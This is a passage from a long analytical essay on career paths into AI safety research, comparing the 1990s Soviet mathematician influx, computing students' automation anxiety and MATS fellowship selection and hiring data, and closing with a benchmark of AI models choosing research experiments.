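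The émigrés amounted to only about 1% of the 29,392 active American mathematicians, but they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. They were soon writing about 12% of the American papers in the ten most Soviet-dominated fields, while their share in the ten most American-dominated fields stayed below 4%.

Borjas and Doran estimate that an American whose mix of fields matched the Soviet mix perfectly would have lost 2.2 papers over those 17 years, about a third of the average output. Hardly anyone matched it that closely. On their scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), American doctoral supervisors averaged 0.09. Someone at 0.3 would have lost about a tenth of the average output. The quarter of Americans with the greatest overlap also produced about a fifth fewer papers in the most-cited 10%.

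Young mathematicians lost the most. For those in their first ten years of publishing, a perfect match with Soviet fields tripled the yearly chance that they would give up publishing, and a match of 0.3 raised it by about 40%. The effect on people with longer careers was small enough to be chance. Younger mathematicians in departments that hired an émigré were about 10 percentage points more likely to move to another institution. Those who left such departments typically went to places that had published about 90% fewer papers. The arrivals may not have caused every move, since some of those who left may have failed to get tenure before an émigré filled the vacancy.

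Borjas and Doran found no sign that the 336 outstanding émigrés had made American mathematics much more productive. Between 1992 and 1999, the existing American mathematicians published about 600 fewer papers a year than their earlier careers would have predicted, while the émigrés published about 370 a year. The net shortfall was too small to distinguish from zero. The prediction is rough, because the Americans with the least overlap published 39% more than it implied.

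Their main explanation is that the number of jobs hardly grew. Doctorate-granting departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with PhDs in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Harvard's president and its mathematics chair, Arthur Jaffe, asked 54 foundations for money to bring Soviet mathematicians into American departments, and all of them refused. In 1991–92, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired faculty. Unemployment among new American PhDs in mathematics had reached 12% in 1991.

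### Changing topic within mathematics

Many American mathematicians responded by switching to other fields of mathematics. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) followed people whose first paper was in one of the ten largest Soviet fields. In the 1980s, 30–35% of their later papers were outside those fields, and by 2005 about half were. Throughout the period, mathematicians who started in other fields wrote about 20% of their later papers in the Soviet fields, so there was little movement towards the newcomers' fields.

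New entrants avoided the crowded fields too. The share of American mathematicians who wrote their first paper in one of the ten Soviet fields fell from 32% before 1992 to 25% afterwards. Relative to the share in the rest of the world, where the influx was smaller, it fell by 5.5 percentage points.

Borjas and Doran explain these moves with a simple model. Suppose that the influx raises the number of mathematicians in Soviet-style fields by a proportion m₁ and in other fields by a smaller proportion m₂. The value of a person's work in the first group of fields, relative to the second, then changes by about

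(s − 1/ε) · (m₁ − m₂)

Here s measures how much people gain from having more ideas around them in their own field, and ε measures how easily research in one field can stand in for research in another. If s is larger than 1/ε, newcomers make a field more attractive. If it is smaller, they make it less attractive, because they compete for the same jobs and attention. Changing fields is hard, so people leave only if staying would hurt them more than moving. The steady movement out of Soviet-style fields therefore suggests that competition greatly outweighed the benefit of new ideas for most people.

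Before 1992, mathematicians from Soviet-style fields who moved to another field published their first paper there 2.3 years after their previous paper. After 1992, the gap was 5.1 years. Perhaps it grew because too many people were trying to learn the same new subjects at once. But Borjas and Doran acknowledge that a long gap could also be a cause of the move, since someone who can't get papers published may try something new.

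The most prolific 1% mostly stayed in their fields. They could change fields more quickly than others, so Borjas and Doran think they stayed because they gained the most from the émigrés' ideas. Others adapted by working together. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* reports that after 1990, research teams grew more in subfields rich in Soviet work than in other subfields, and that their members became more specialised.

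These studies trace people through their papers, so they provide little information about those who left research. Some took jobs with heavier teaching loads and others went to Wall Street, but nobody counted how many did each.

### How a rival mathematician differs from AI

An AI that proves a theorem first threatens a young mathematician in a similar way to an émigré who does so. Either can very quickly make years of specialised training less valuable, and journals and hiring committees have limited attention in both cases.

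But the émigrés needed jobs, and once hired they taught and supervised students. Those students went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. AI doesn't fill professorships itself, so it threatens them only if universities decide they need fewer mathematicians. That could take much longer than a bad hiring season, but the cuts might be permanent.

The Soviet influx was also limited in size and concentrated in certain fields, so an American mathematician could escape much of the competition by moving to statistics. AI can work in every field and is still improving. If it increases the supply of research by the same proportion everywhere, m₁ − m₂ is zero and there is no reason in the model to change fields, just as there was none when the hazard rate was equal in mathematics and AI safety. Someone who moves to a field where AI is arriving more slowly may have to move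 again.

Another difference is that far more people can work with AI than could have worked with 336 émigrés. Only 2.8% of the American mathematicians ever wrote a paper with an émigré. Among those with the greatest overlap, the ones who did avoided the fall in highly cited papers, although they may have been stronger to begin with. Wider access to AI might let more people keep up their output, but it wouldn't help them much in competing for jobs, because other candidates would have AI too.

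### Computing students look for safer work

Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 students at the University of Toronto. Thirteen said that AI had discouraged them from software engineering or development. Many saw AI research and quantum computing as safer because they require more specialised knowledge. One student would probably not have chosen to focus on AI if it weren't changing the industry so much. Another, who had never planned on graduate school, was now seriously considering it.

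Like the American mathematicians in the 1990s, the students were more inclined to change specialism than to leave their subject. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, the 28 who completed a questionnaire averaged 4.3 for feeling discouraged from certain jobs and 3.2 for having left a field or considered leaving one. The sample was small and came from one department. Students were recruited through flyers and acquaintances, and anxious students had more reason to take part.

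Working in AI looks like a doubtful refuge for the students now that some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Even in January, one of the graduate students who planned to work in AI feared that too many others would do the same, and another feared that a big technology company might lay them off anyway. Two students worried about the ethics of using AI to develop AI, but neither described this as a reason to choose a career.

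Six of the seven international students felt pressure to find a job so that they could stay in Canada, and three preferred to go straight into industry rather than to graduate school for that reason. Fear of automation can therefore lead some students to train for longer and others to take the first available job.

It is hard to tell how much of the anxiety comes from AI. American cuts to research funding can't directly explain what students in Toronto feel, but the general job market might. Farooqi and colleagues note that at the end of 2025, unemployment in Canada was 13.3% among people aged 15 to 24 and 6.0% among those aged 25 to 54.

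Remote work may also have reduced entry-level employment. Steele and Cruz describe a payroll study that found employment falling by up to 13% among less experienced American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. They also describe research by Lambert and Schindler, who used job postings and hires from four countries and concluded that remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did. Training a junior colleague costs more when nobody is in the office. The effects of remote work and AI are difficult to separate because the jobs that people can do from home are mostly the ones that AI can help with, with a correlation of 0.7.

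Application figures could help if they were broken down by subject and degree level. Cuts in research funding should reduce funded doctoral places but have much less effect on applications for first degrees. A hiring slump should put students off computing only until employers start recruiting again. If AI is the reason, students should keep avoiding software engineering after hiring recovers but still apply for specialisms they consider safe. Total computer science enrolment would not show this last effect, because a student who switches from software engineering to machine learning is still a computer science student.

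### The cobweb model

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman studied a related problem in the 1970s, when the number of engineering graduates kept swinging between too many and too few. In his cobweb model, these swings happen because students choose a subject based on the current job market but graduate into a later one.

Suppose a temporary slump cuts engineers' starting pay to 10% below normal. Suppose each 1% fall in pay leads 1.6% fewer students to choose engineering, and each 1% shortage of graduates raises pay by 0.5%. The slump reduces the intake by 16%. Four years later employers are hiring normally again, but there are 16% too few graduates, so pay is 8% above normal. The high pay attracts about 13% too many students, and when they graduate, pay falls to 6.4% below normal. Each swing is 0.8 times the size of the one before (1.6 × 0.5), so the swings gradually die out. If the product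 were above 1, they would grow.

A student who understood the cycle would enrol during the slump and graduate into the shortage. If enough students did this, the cycle would disappear. The model therefore works best where students know little about future demand and can't see how many others are making the same choice.

Applications to American radiology programs rose and fell, but this didn't cause a shortage of trainees because there were always more applicants than posts. The students who stayed away around 2019 affected who became radiologists much more than how many did.

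Automation can also break the cycle, because pay recovers in Freeman's model only if demand does. If AI has permanently taken over the work, students are right to avoid the subject, and any who enrol hoping for a shortage will be disappointed. In the first year or two, students may struggle to tell a temporary slump from a permanent loss of jobs.

### What to expect in AI safety

In all three cases, people were more likely to worry or change specialism than to leave their profession. The radiology surveys suggest that far fewer young mathematicians will leave academia than the 70% who felt less likely to stay. The 1990s give more reason for concern, since many young Americans did stop publishing. But those who changed direction and kept publishing usually remained mathematicians. A number theorist who wants to leave the field will probably consider another part of mathematics, or mathematical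 work at an AI company, before AI safety.

If a wave of applicants comes, the number of people who enter AI safety may grow by much less than the number who apply, as in radiology. A fellowship as selective as Pivotal could fill its places even if most applicants lost interest. It can't take many more people without extra money and mentors, so more applicants would mainly lower each person's chances. The cobweb effect should also be weaker for fellowships than for doctorates, because fellows start looking for work within months and doctoral students only after several years.

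Established stars seem the least likely to move, judging by the most prolific American mathematicians of the 1990s. Jacob Tsimerman is an exception, and his reasons show where the comparison fails. Hinton's forecast gave radiology students a reason to avoid radiology, but no reason to choose any particular specialty instead. The Soviet émigrés threatened only people's job prospects. AI can drive people out of mathematics and also give them a reason to work on AI safety, and none of these earlier cases can show how strong that second effect is.

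The Soviet case may be a better guide to what happens to people who already work in AI safety. If a few hundred mathematicians moved into the field, most would probably choose theoretical work such as agent foundations, which has few researchers now. Junior researchers there would then compete with newcomers who had stronger publication records, as young American mathematicians did in 1992. They should fare better if funders pay for additional jobs, which the 54 foundations declined to do for mathematics. MAISI's grant is new money, but it does not directly help junior researchers who need permanent posts.

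## Who applies, who is admitted and where they go

The most detailed public record of how people get into AI safety comes from MATS's tenth cohort, in summer 2026. MATS (2026), dated 10 May, analyses the selection process in 31 parts. The analyses are unsigned, but they use MATS's internal application records and recommend changes to its next selection round. Some of the takeaways contradict the tables, and the tables are more reliable.

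### From application to offer

According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer cohort. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, which left 1,991. AI then graded their applications against written criteria, and 804 people advanced to the mentors, who ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

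MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* counts 1,059 people at the mentors' stage, not 804. On either count, the AI grading removed more people than any other step. Of the 108 applicants who accepted an offer, 40 went to the "stream" (a mentor or group of mentors) they had listed first.

Applicants could choose more than one research track, so the table counts some people more than once. Each track's offer rate is the share of its applicants who received an offer from any track.

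| Track | Applied | Reached mentors | Ranked | Offers | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

Compute infrastructure had the lowest offer rate of any track. Theory applicants did better than empirical ones at only one stage, when mentors ranked 33% of the theory applicants who reached them, compared with 23% of the empirical ones. These results don't match the claim in the takeaways that people on the theory and compute infrastructure tracks got through most stages at higher rates than those on the empirical track. Only 48% of the ranked theory applicants got an offer, compared with 73% on the empirical track, perhaps because there were more good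 theory applicants than places with theory mentors. The difference in final offer rates between the theory and empirical tracks is small enough to be chance.

Applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on an application for an earlier MATS cohort, including 13 on stream-specific questions and 3 on a work test, and getting no offer. In the summer round, 393 people reached a test, an interview or a ranking but received no offer. If each of them spent as long as yeedrag, they spent about 8,600 hours in total, more than four years of full-time work.

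### Whether automation brought more applicants

MATS received 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 1,454 for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026, according to its *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Annual growth therefore rose from 23% to 52%. It is fairest to compare summers because the two winter rounds in between, with 878 and 1,296 applications, were each smaller than the summer round before them.

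The 2026 applicants can't have been reacting to the results that alarmed mathematicians, because they applied before an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May and long before the Navier–Stokes announcement. They may have applied because AI can write code, because they feared AI itself, or because MATS's reputation was growing.

MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 applicants, about 26% of the total, had applied before. The other 1,634 were first-time applicants, and they outnumber all the applicants in any of the four earlier rounds, so the growth didn't come only from people reapplying.

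Automation can also increase the number of applications without increasing interest in AI safety, because chatbots make applications much quicker to write. Applications to MATS that a detector flagged as AI-written tended to do worse.

Between the summer 2024 round and the winter round that began in early 2026, the share of MATS applicants in the doctoral category rose from 20% to 28%. Their number grew by about half, from roughly 240 to 360, while the whole pool grew by 9%. The share then fell to 8% in summer 2026. The education figures for that round add up to 75%, whereas those for earlier rounds add up to nearly 100%, so the fall probably comes from a change in the form or in how MATS coded the answers. MATS's conclusion that the pool is becoming less formally credentialed doesn't fit the earlier rounds.

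Later application rounds will be more informative. Applications for MATS's autumn 2026 cohort closed on 7 June, after the Erdős result. Those for the winter 2027 cohort closed on 6 September, two days before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Anthropic's safety fellowship set a deadline of 18 October for its January cohort, so its applicants had almost six weeks to consider the news. Pay could still confound comparisons between cohorts, since MATS raised its monthly stipend from $5,000 in autumn to $6,400 in winter.

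### How the score treats a mathematician

On the empirical track, the AI grading produced a single score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution makes up 35% of the total score and is divided into machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Mathematics is therefore 7% of the total, and machine-learning engineering 17.5%. The score also depends on how close an applicant's research experience is to the work of the streams they want to join. Directly relevant experience counts in full, adjacent experience is multiplied by 0.85, and distant experience by 0.60.

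Two invented applicants serve as an example, with each attribute marked out of 10. One is a strong pure mathematician who has barely trained a model, and the other is an average machine-learning graduate.

| | Weight | Mathematician | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 0.50 | 9 × 0.60 = 5.4 | 5 × 1.00 = 5 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.175 | 2 | 7 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 4 | 6 |
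| Mathematics | 0.07 | 10 | 5 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 | 6 | 6 |
| Total score | | 5.1 | 5.6 |

The graduate wins, mainly because of the relevance rule. The mathematician loses 1.8 points because the research is distant, and gains only 0.7 for a perfect mathematics score. If the grader had classed the same research as adjacent, the mathematician would have scored 6.2 and won comfortably. So a number theorist applying to the empirical track would probably do better to explain how their earlier research relates to a particular stream's work before spending months on engineering practice.

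MATS chose these weights by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* then calculated which weights would have best predicted the mentors' rankings. The weight on mathematics rose from 7% to 23%, the weight on research skills rose from 50% to 57%, and the weight on machine-learning engineering fell to zero. With the fitted weights, the mathematician outscores the graduate by 6.3 to 5.2, even with the discount for distant research.

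This is thin evidence for changing the formula. The analysis covers 480 applicants, of whom mentors ranked 65. The existing weights score a randomly chosen ranked applicant above a randomly chosen unranked one 67% of the time, and the fitted weights do so 71% of the time, with wide and overlapping margins of error. All 480 had also already reached the mentors, in most cases by scoring well. Applicants with weak engineering usually got that far only by being strong at something else, so engineering will look less useful in this group than it is among applicants in general.

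MATS also concluded that its relevance multipliers were close to the best possible. But for distant research it tried only values between 0.4 and 0.7, and the hypothetical mathematician would overtake the graduate at about 0.72. The test therefore doesn't rule out a higher multiplier that would change who gets through.

Weights like these are defensible. The winter 2027 fellowship lasts 12 weeks, and a fellow who spends six of them learning to train models loses half the programme. The volunteer mentor loses much of the benefit too. This argument weakens as AI takes over the engineering, because a mathematician has less to learn first. The formula also applies only to the empirical track, and mathematicians can apply to the theory track as well.

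Mathematicians can improve their chances by choosing the right mentors. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* examines which attributes went with a high ranking in different kinds of stream. Mathematics mattered most in the eight interpretability streams, where an applicant one standard deviation better at it had about three times the odds of being ranked. Streams working on AI control and oversight gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. The document's takeaway calls mathematics strongly negative for control streams, but its table shows a small positive effect.

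Some applicants got in despite a low score. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes 14 applicants who advanced because they did well on a coding test. Mentors ranked five of these 14, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the ordinary way. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, also selects fellows through a separate process. Fourteen of Nanda's trainees had failed the AI grading, and mentors ranked eight of them.

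Selection from applications is unreliable. What MATS knew about applicants explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. In three consecutive cohorts, the coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Both results cover only people who were admitted, so they understate a test's value, because the weakest candidates were never rated. Still, just missing the cut is weak evidence about a mathematician's ability.

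### Places and jobs across the field

MATS is less selective than many of its competitors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) finds that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and Pivotal puts the range for programmes like its own at 1–5%. These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten programmes would have a 26% chance of at least one offer. But the programmes look for similar qualities in applicants, so the true chance is lower for most people and much higher for a few.

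Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's 2025 count of people in the whole field. Some of them will be counted more than once. In a set of 647 profiles from nine fellowships, 21.5% of people had done at least one other fellowship. Some programmes took fewer fellows than they had room for, so a shortage of places can't be the only reason for the low acceptance rates.

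Few AI safety jobs are open to people early in their careers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected the 69 vacancies that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6% (about four jobs) were clearly open to this group, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Employers are short of experienced people who could supervise juniors.

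The other half of the vacancies gave no clear sign of seniority, and some may suit a new fellow. Only 11 of the 69 stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. The sample also misses organisations without a public feed of vacancies and jobs that go to someone the employer already knows. A former fellow is more likely to hear about those jobs than a mathematician who has just left a department.

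### Experienced professionals who try to move

Experienced professionals are also trying to enter AI safety. A recent set of interviews covered 18 who had made a serious effort to join the field, and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. The newcomers averaged about 15 years' experience, in fields such as technology, law, government, health care and education. Most of them had come forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so people with a grievance may be over-represented.

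Their main motives were concern about catastrophic risk, a wish to use their experience on something important, and a sense of responsibility, which some linked to having children or working close to the technology. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Losing their own work to AI was not among the main reasons. However, five interviewees said that public discussion of AI risk was reaching new professions just as disruption in government, nonprofits and big technology companies was putting experienced people on the job market. A layoff can give someone time to act on a worry they have had for years, even if automation caused neither.

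Employers receive plenty of applications, but posts have stayed open for months. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post on special projects. Recruiters spent from 30 seconds on a CV to about five minutes on a candidate. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage.

One reason may be that employers struggle to judge outsiders' qualifications. Three organisations said they had this problem, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. Five people involved in hiring described questions that were meant to test candidates' values but in practice tested their familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. One candidate with ten years in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind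 of project would count.

In MATS's data, too, references from people at AI safety organisations were the most useful for getting in. These referees may know better what the work requires. But a number theorist's referees are other number theorists, and someone who has never read the applicant's papers has to interpret their praise.

Employers have reasons to be careful with CVs. One found that candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Recruiters also met applicants who had tailored their CVs too closely to the job advertisement and couldn't discuss the experience they listed. AI has made such CVs easy to produce, which makes it harder to trust an honest CV from someone in an unfamiliar profession. Work tests avoid this problem, but they take time. One senior candidate went through eight stages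 over eight months, including eight hours of work tests and a trial, for a job managing a small team.

Seven of those trying to move could no longer justify the effort. Five had started their own projects, and three more were considering it. Three won a grant or a paid fellowship. Spending eight months trying to move is feasible for a tenured mathematician on leave, but probably not for a postdoc whose contract ends in the summer.

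### What happens to former fellows

MATS says that 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded organisations or companies in the field. If the 80% figure held for all fellowships, 1,600 to 2,000 of the people finishing in 2026 would go on to work in AI safety. But McAleese's growth rates imply only about 300 additional jobs a year. Either the field is growing several times faster than that, or most fellowships send a much smaller share of their fellows into it than MATS does, or many of those counted as working on AI safety don't have a job in it.

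An earlier survey suggests that the third explanation is at least part of the answer. In 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes what they were doing, and 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers, often on short grants. Only 72 people replied, 46% of those eligible. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the true share would be 36%. That is unlikely, but people whose plans had failed had less reason to reply, so 78% may be too high.

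The 80% figure may have better evidence behind it, since MATS said in 2024 that it was tracing each alumnus separately. Christopher Clay, who assembled the 647 profiles, also found about 80% across the nine fellowships, but he used no formal definition of working in AI safety and described the results as directional.

Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure the fellowship's effect. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have done the programme without a stipend. Thomas-Walters takes this as a sign that many of them were so motivated that they would have entered the field anyway.

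On this argument, a fellowship adds to the field only if the fellow would not otherwise have entered it and the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. The second condition matters more when hundreds of people apply for each job. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with better skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills make the field more productive. The other three benefits mostly help one candidate beat another, although they also save employers some searching.

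Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get strong people into safety careers as fast as possible, so it shouldn't be judged only on whether they would have arrived eventually. This is fair if automation is close. Under the hazard formula with a rate of 0.35 a year, starting six months earlier makes a career worth about 19% more. But in the 2024 survey, only 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months.

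Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out, and checking who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. MATS already has the scores, and many of the outcomes are on LinkedIn. The study could start with the 126 people who received offers and the 63 on the waiting list. With groups of that size, though, it could reliably detect only differences of around 20 percentage points or more, and some who missed out will have joined another fellowship. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling several programmes.

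Someone who works with the training programme ML4Good objected that its courses exist mainly for the best three participants out of 15, and that a comparison of applicants near the cut-off would miss them. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both arguments may be right, and which is stronger probably depends on the applicant's background. A top machine-learning student has many ways into AI safety, while an equally able topologist may know nobody in the field. If so, a programme that mostly admits people with directly relevant experience may be choosing those whose careers it changes least.

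In 2023, the funder Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), 60% named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, at 25%. This supports the view that field-building changes careers, but the survey covered people the funder already considered promising and mostly missed those whom the same programmes had failed to influence.

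### Safety work or capability work

Some former fellows go on to make AI more powerful. MATS acknowledged in 2023 that training programmes might encourage people who end up in capability work, and called this and related worries "real and important concerns".

Estimates of how many MATS alumni go on to work on capabilities range from 1.4% to 11%. In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) reported doing so, and MATS listed two more who had answered too late to be included. Two of these three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general ability, though one of them described the job as alignment as well. Clay's rough count found about 30 people, or 4.5%, at leading AI companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. More recently, someone from MATS wrote that its career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities,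 which puts the capabilities group at 11% of the two combined.

These figures cover different people, and Clay's include fellows in policy and journalism, who would rarely be hired to train models. But the two figures based on career records are well above the survey figure. The highest is probably the best guide for technical fellows, because it comes from following MATS alumni over time and MATS had no reason to exaggerate it.

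Most of the disagreement is about how much harm this does. A participant in the discussion of the Coefficient Giving article imagined a field of 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each side, the ratio of capability to safety researchers would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. The person from MATS went further and guessed that one typical new safety researcher might make up for 100 new capability researchers, or perhaps 10, because so many people already work on capabilities.

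Nobody in the discussion had measured these effects. A programme that produces eight safety recruits for every capability recruit does net harm only if the average capability recruit does more than eight times as much damage as the average safety recruit does good. That seems unlikely for typical recruits, but averages can mislead when a few people have very large effects. Another participant said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. Counting those companies might make the record strongly negative.

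The article's writer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, answered that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the movement that now worries about them. The writer thought that without both, the world would have faced the same risks a little later and with much less understanding. The writer also expects future recruits to speed up AI development much less than past ones did, because AI now attracts so much money from people with no interest in safety. This second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing how history would have gone.

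All these counts include safety posts at AI companies, such as Tsimerman's at OpenAI, but a job title doesn't show whether the work makes AI safer. One critic in the discussion argued that research which makes today's models reliable enough to sell may speed up AI without solving the harder problem of controlling much more capable systems. On that view, some of the eight should be counted with the one. A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* had earlier worried that the programme was producing a disproportionate number of fellows who wanted to join the leading companies.

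The companies' own fellowships make that route more direct. Anthropic has had more than 200 safety fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety there. Anthropic doesn't require fellows to have a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning, and it lists mathematicians among its successful fellows. Its fellowship may be one of the more accessible ways into AI safety for mathematicians who would get a lower empirical score from MATS, if they are willing to work with an AI company.

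Automation may reduce the harm done when fellows go into capability work. A fellowship does harm this way only if the fellow would otherwise have stayed out of AI. In 2024, a number theorist who went from a fellowship to a pretraining team might well have remained in number theory without the fellowship. By autumn 2026, senior mathematicians were leaving for AI companies without any fellowship, so more of the fellows who went into capability work would probably have done so anyway.

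## What employers want when AI does more of the research

Fellows who finish in 2026 are looking for work with employers who give a growing share of their experiments to AI. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed and how they expected those needs to change. The interviews predate the AI results of 2026, so some of these expectations can already be checked.

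### What the employers told MATS

John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews and wrote the report, calls it a synthesis of impressions, and it contains few counts. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviews were about governance. MATS also stands to benefit from the report's conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring.

The employers mainly lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, and money alone doesn't fix the shortage. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision from the start, and they trust a reference from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than interviews or publications. A few larger organisations had spare supervisors but couldn't get approval for more posts.

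AI companies separate safety research from implementation. Researchers test new ideas, while implementers build the successful ones into products. An implementer might have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly give this work to their existing engineers, who know the systems. Former fellows are therefore mainly candidates for research jobs, where AI is taking over much of the daily work.

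### The automation paradox

As AI does more, employers expect more of the people they hire, which MATS calls the automation paradox. Employers told MATS that senior engineers got much more out of AI agents than junior ones did, even though agents that write code and run experiments should make it easier for an inexperienced person to contribute. Senior engineers notice when AI has designed something badly and tell it what to fix, while junior engineers often accept the output, and someone has to rewrite the tangled code later.

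An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that without AI a senior engineer finishes two pieces of work a day and a junior engineer finishes one. With agents, each produces ten pieces a day, but three are seriously flawed. Flawed pieces don't count toward the day's output, and each flaw the engineer misses leads to rewriting that takes as much work as three more pieces. A senior engineer who catches 90% of the flaws then has a net output of 6.1 pieces a day, and a junior who catches a third of them has a net output of 1. The senior engineer's output has gone from twice the junior's to about six times, while the junior's hasn't changed.

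But if only one piece in ten is flawed, the senior produces 8.7 and the junior 7. The paradox depends on how often AI makes mistakes that only an experienced person would notice. It could fade as the models improve, though by then an employer might need fewer engineers, senior or junior.

The employers expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, or between late 2027 and 2030. They expected to put more weight on research taste, strategic judgment, working with people, and the ability to direct AI systems.

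### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS sorts safety researchers and the people around them into three types, which it introduced in May 2024 after an earlier round of 31 interviews.

| Type | Work | Main demand in 2024 | Expectation in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly within an existing research agenda | AI companies and small organisations | Most wanted now, but less needed as AI does more experiments |
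| Connector | Creates new research agendas | Some academic groups; elsewhere, usually a founder | More valuable within two years |
| Amplifier | Manages, coordinates and communicates | Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing demand, especially in governance |

A reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report held up, and worried that the promised jobs for connectors and amplifiers might never appear. Teichman answered that MATS hadn't formally assessed this, but his impression was that the types still made sense and the emphasis was shifting. He said AI companies still wanted iterators, though they admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. They were looking for people who combined the iterator and connector types, or at least for iterators with "extreme research taste".

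Nobody seems to have counted the connector jobs that have opened since. Nearly half of the vacancies in June 2026 had senior titles, which fits the expected shift towards experience, but a title doesn't show whether the person hired will set an agenda or carry one out.

There may also be few jobs for connectors. In 2024, most organisations had one connector, typically the founder, and everyone else iterated on that person's agenda. If AI replaces nine iterators who work for one connector, connectors go from 10% of the staff to 100%, but the number of connector jobs stays the same. That number grows only if someone funds more agendas, which means funding more organisations or more independent teams.

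Becoming a connector also takes years of study and debate about AI safety. A mathematician who has built theories may be better prepared for this work than one who has mostly solved other people's problems, but neither starts out knowing which safety problems matter.

### Choosing experiments

AI has since acquired some of the judgment that employers expected to remain scarce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight unpublished AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

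At least two human experts attempted each problem with the same coding agent and limits, but they couldn't use AI to choose experiments or interpret results. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject beforehand. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

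A model's score is the expert's computing time divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The best models' score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. Most of MATS's interviewees therefore gave their opinions just before models began improving much faster at this kind of judgment.

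The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The problems also came with a quick and accurate measure of success, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, and its score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, but a similar drop would leave Opus 5.5 about level with the experts, who could see their scores.

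None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. This doesn't show a human advantage, because none of the experts' submissions contained one either. Most combined published methods.

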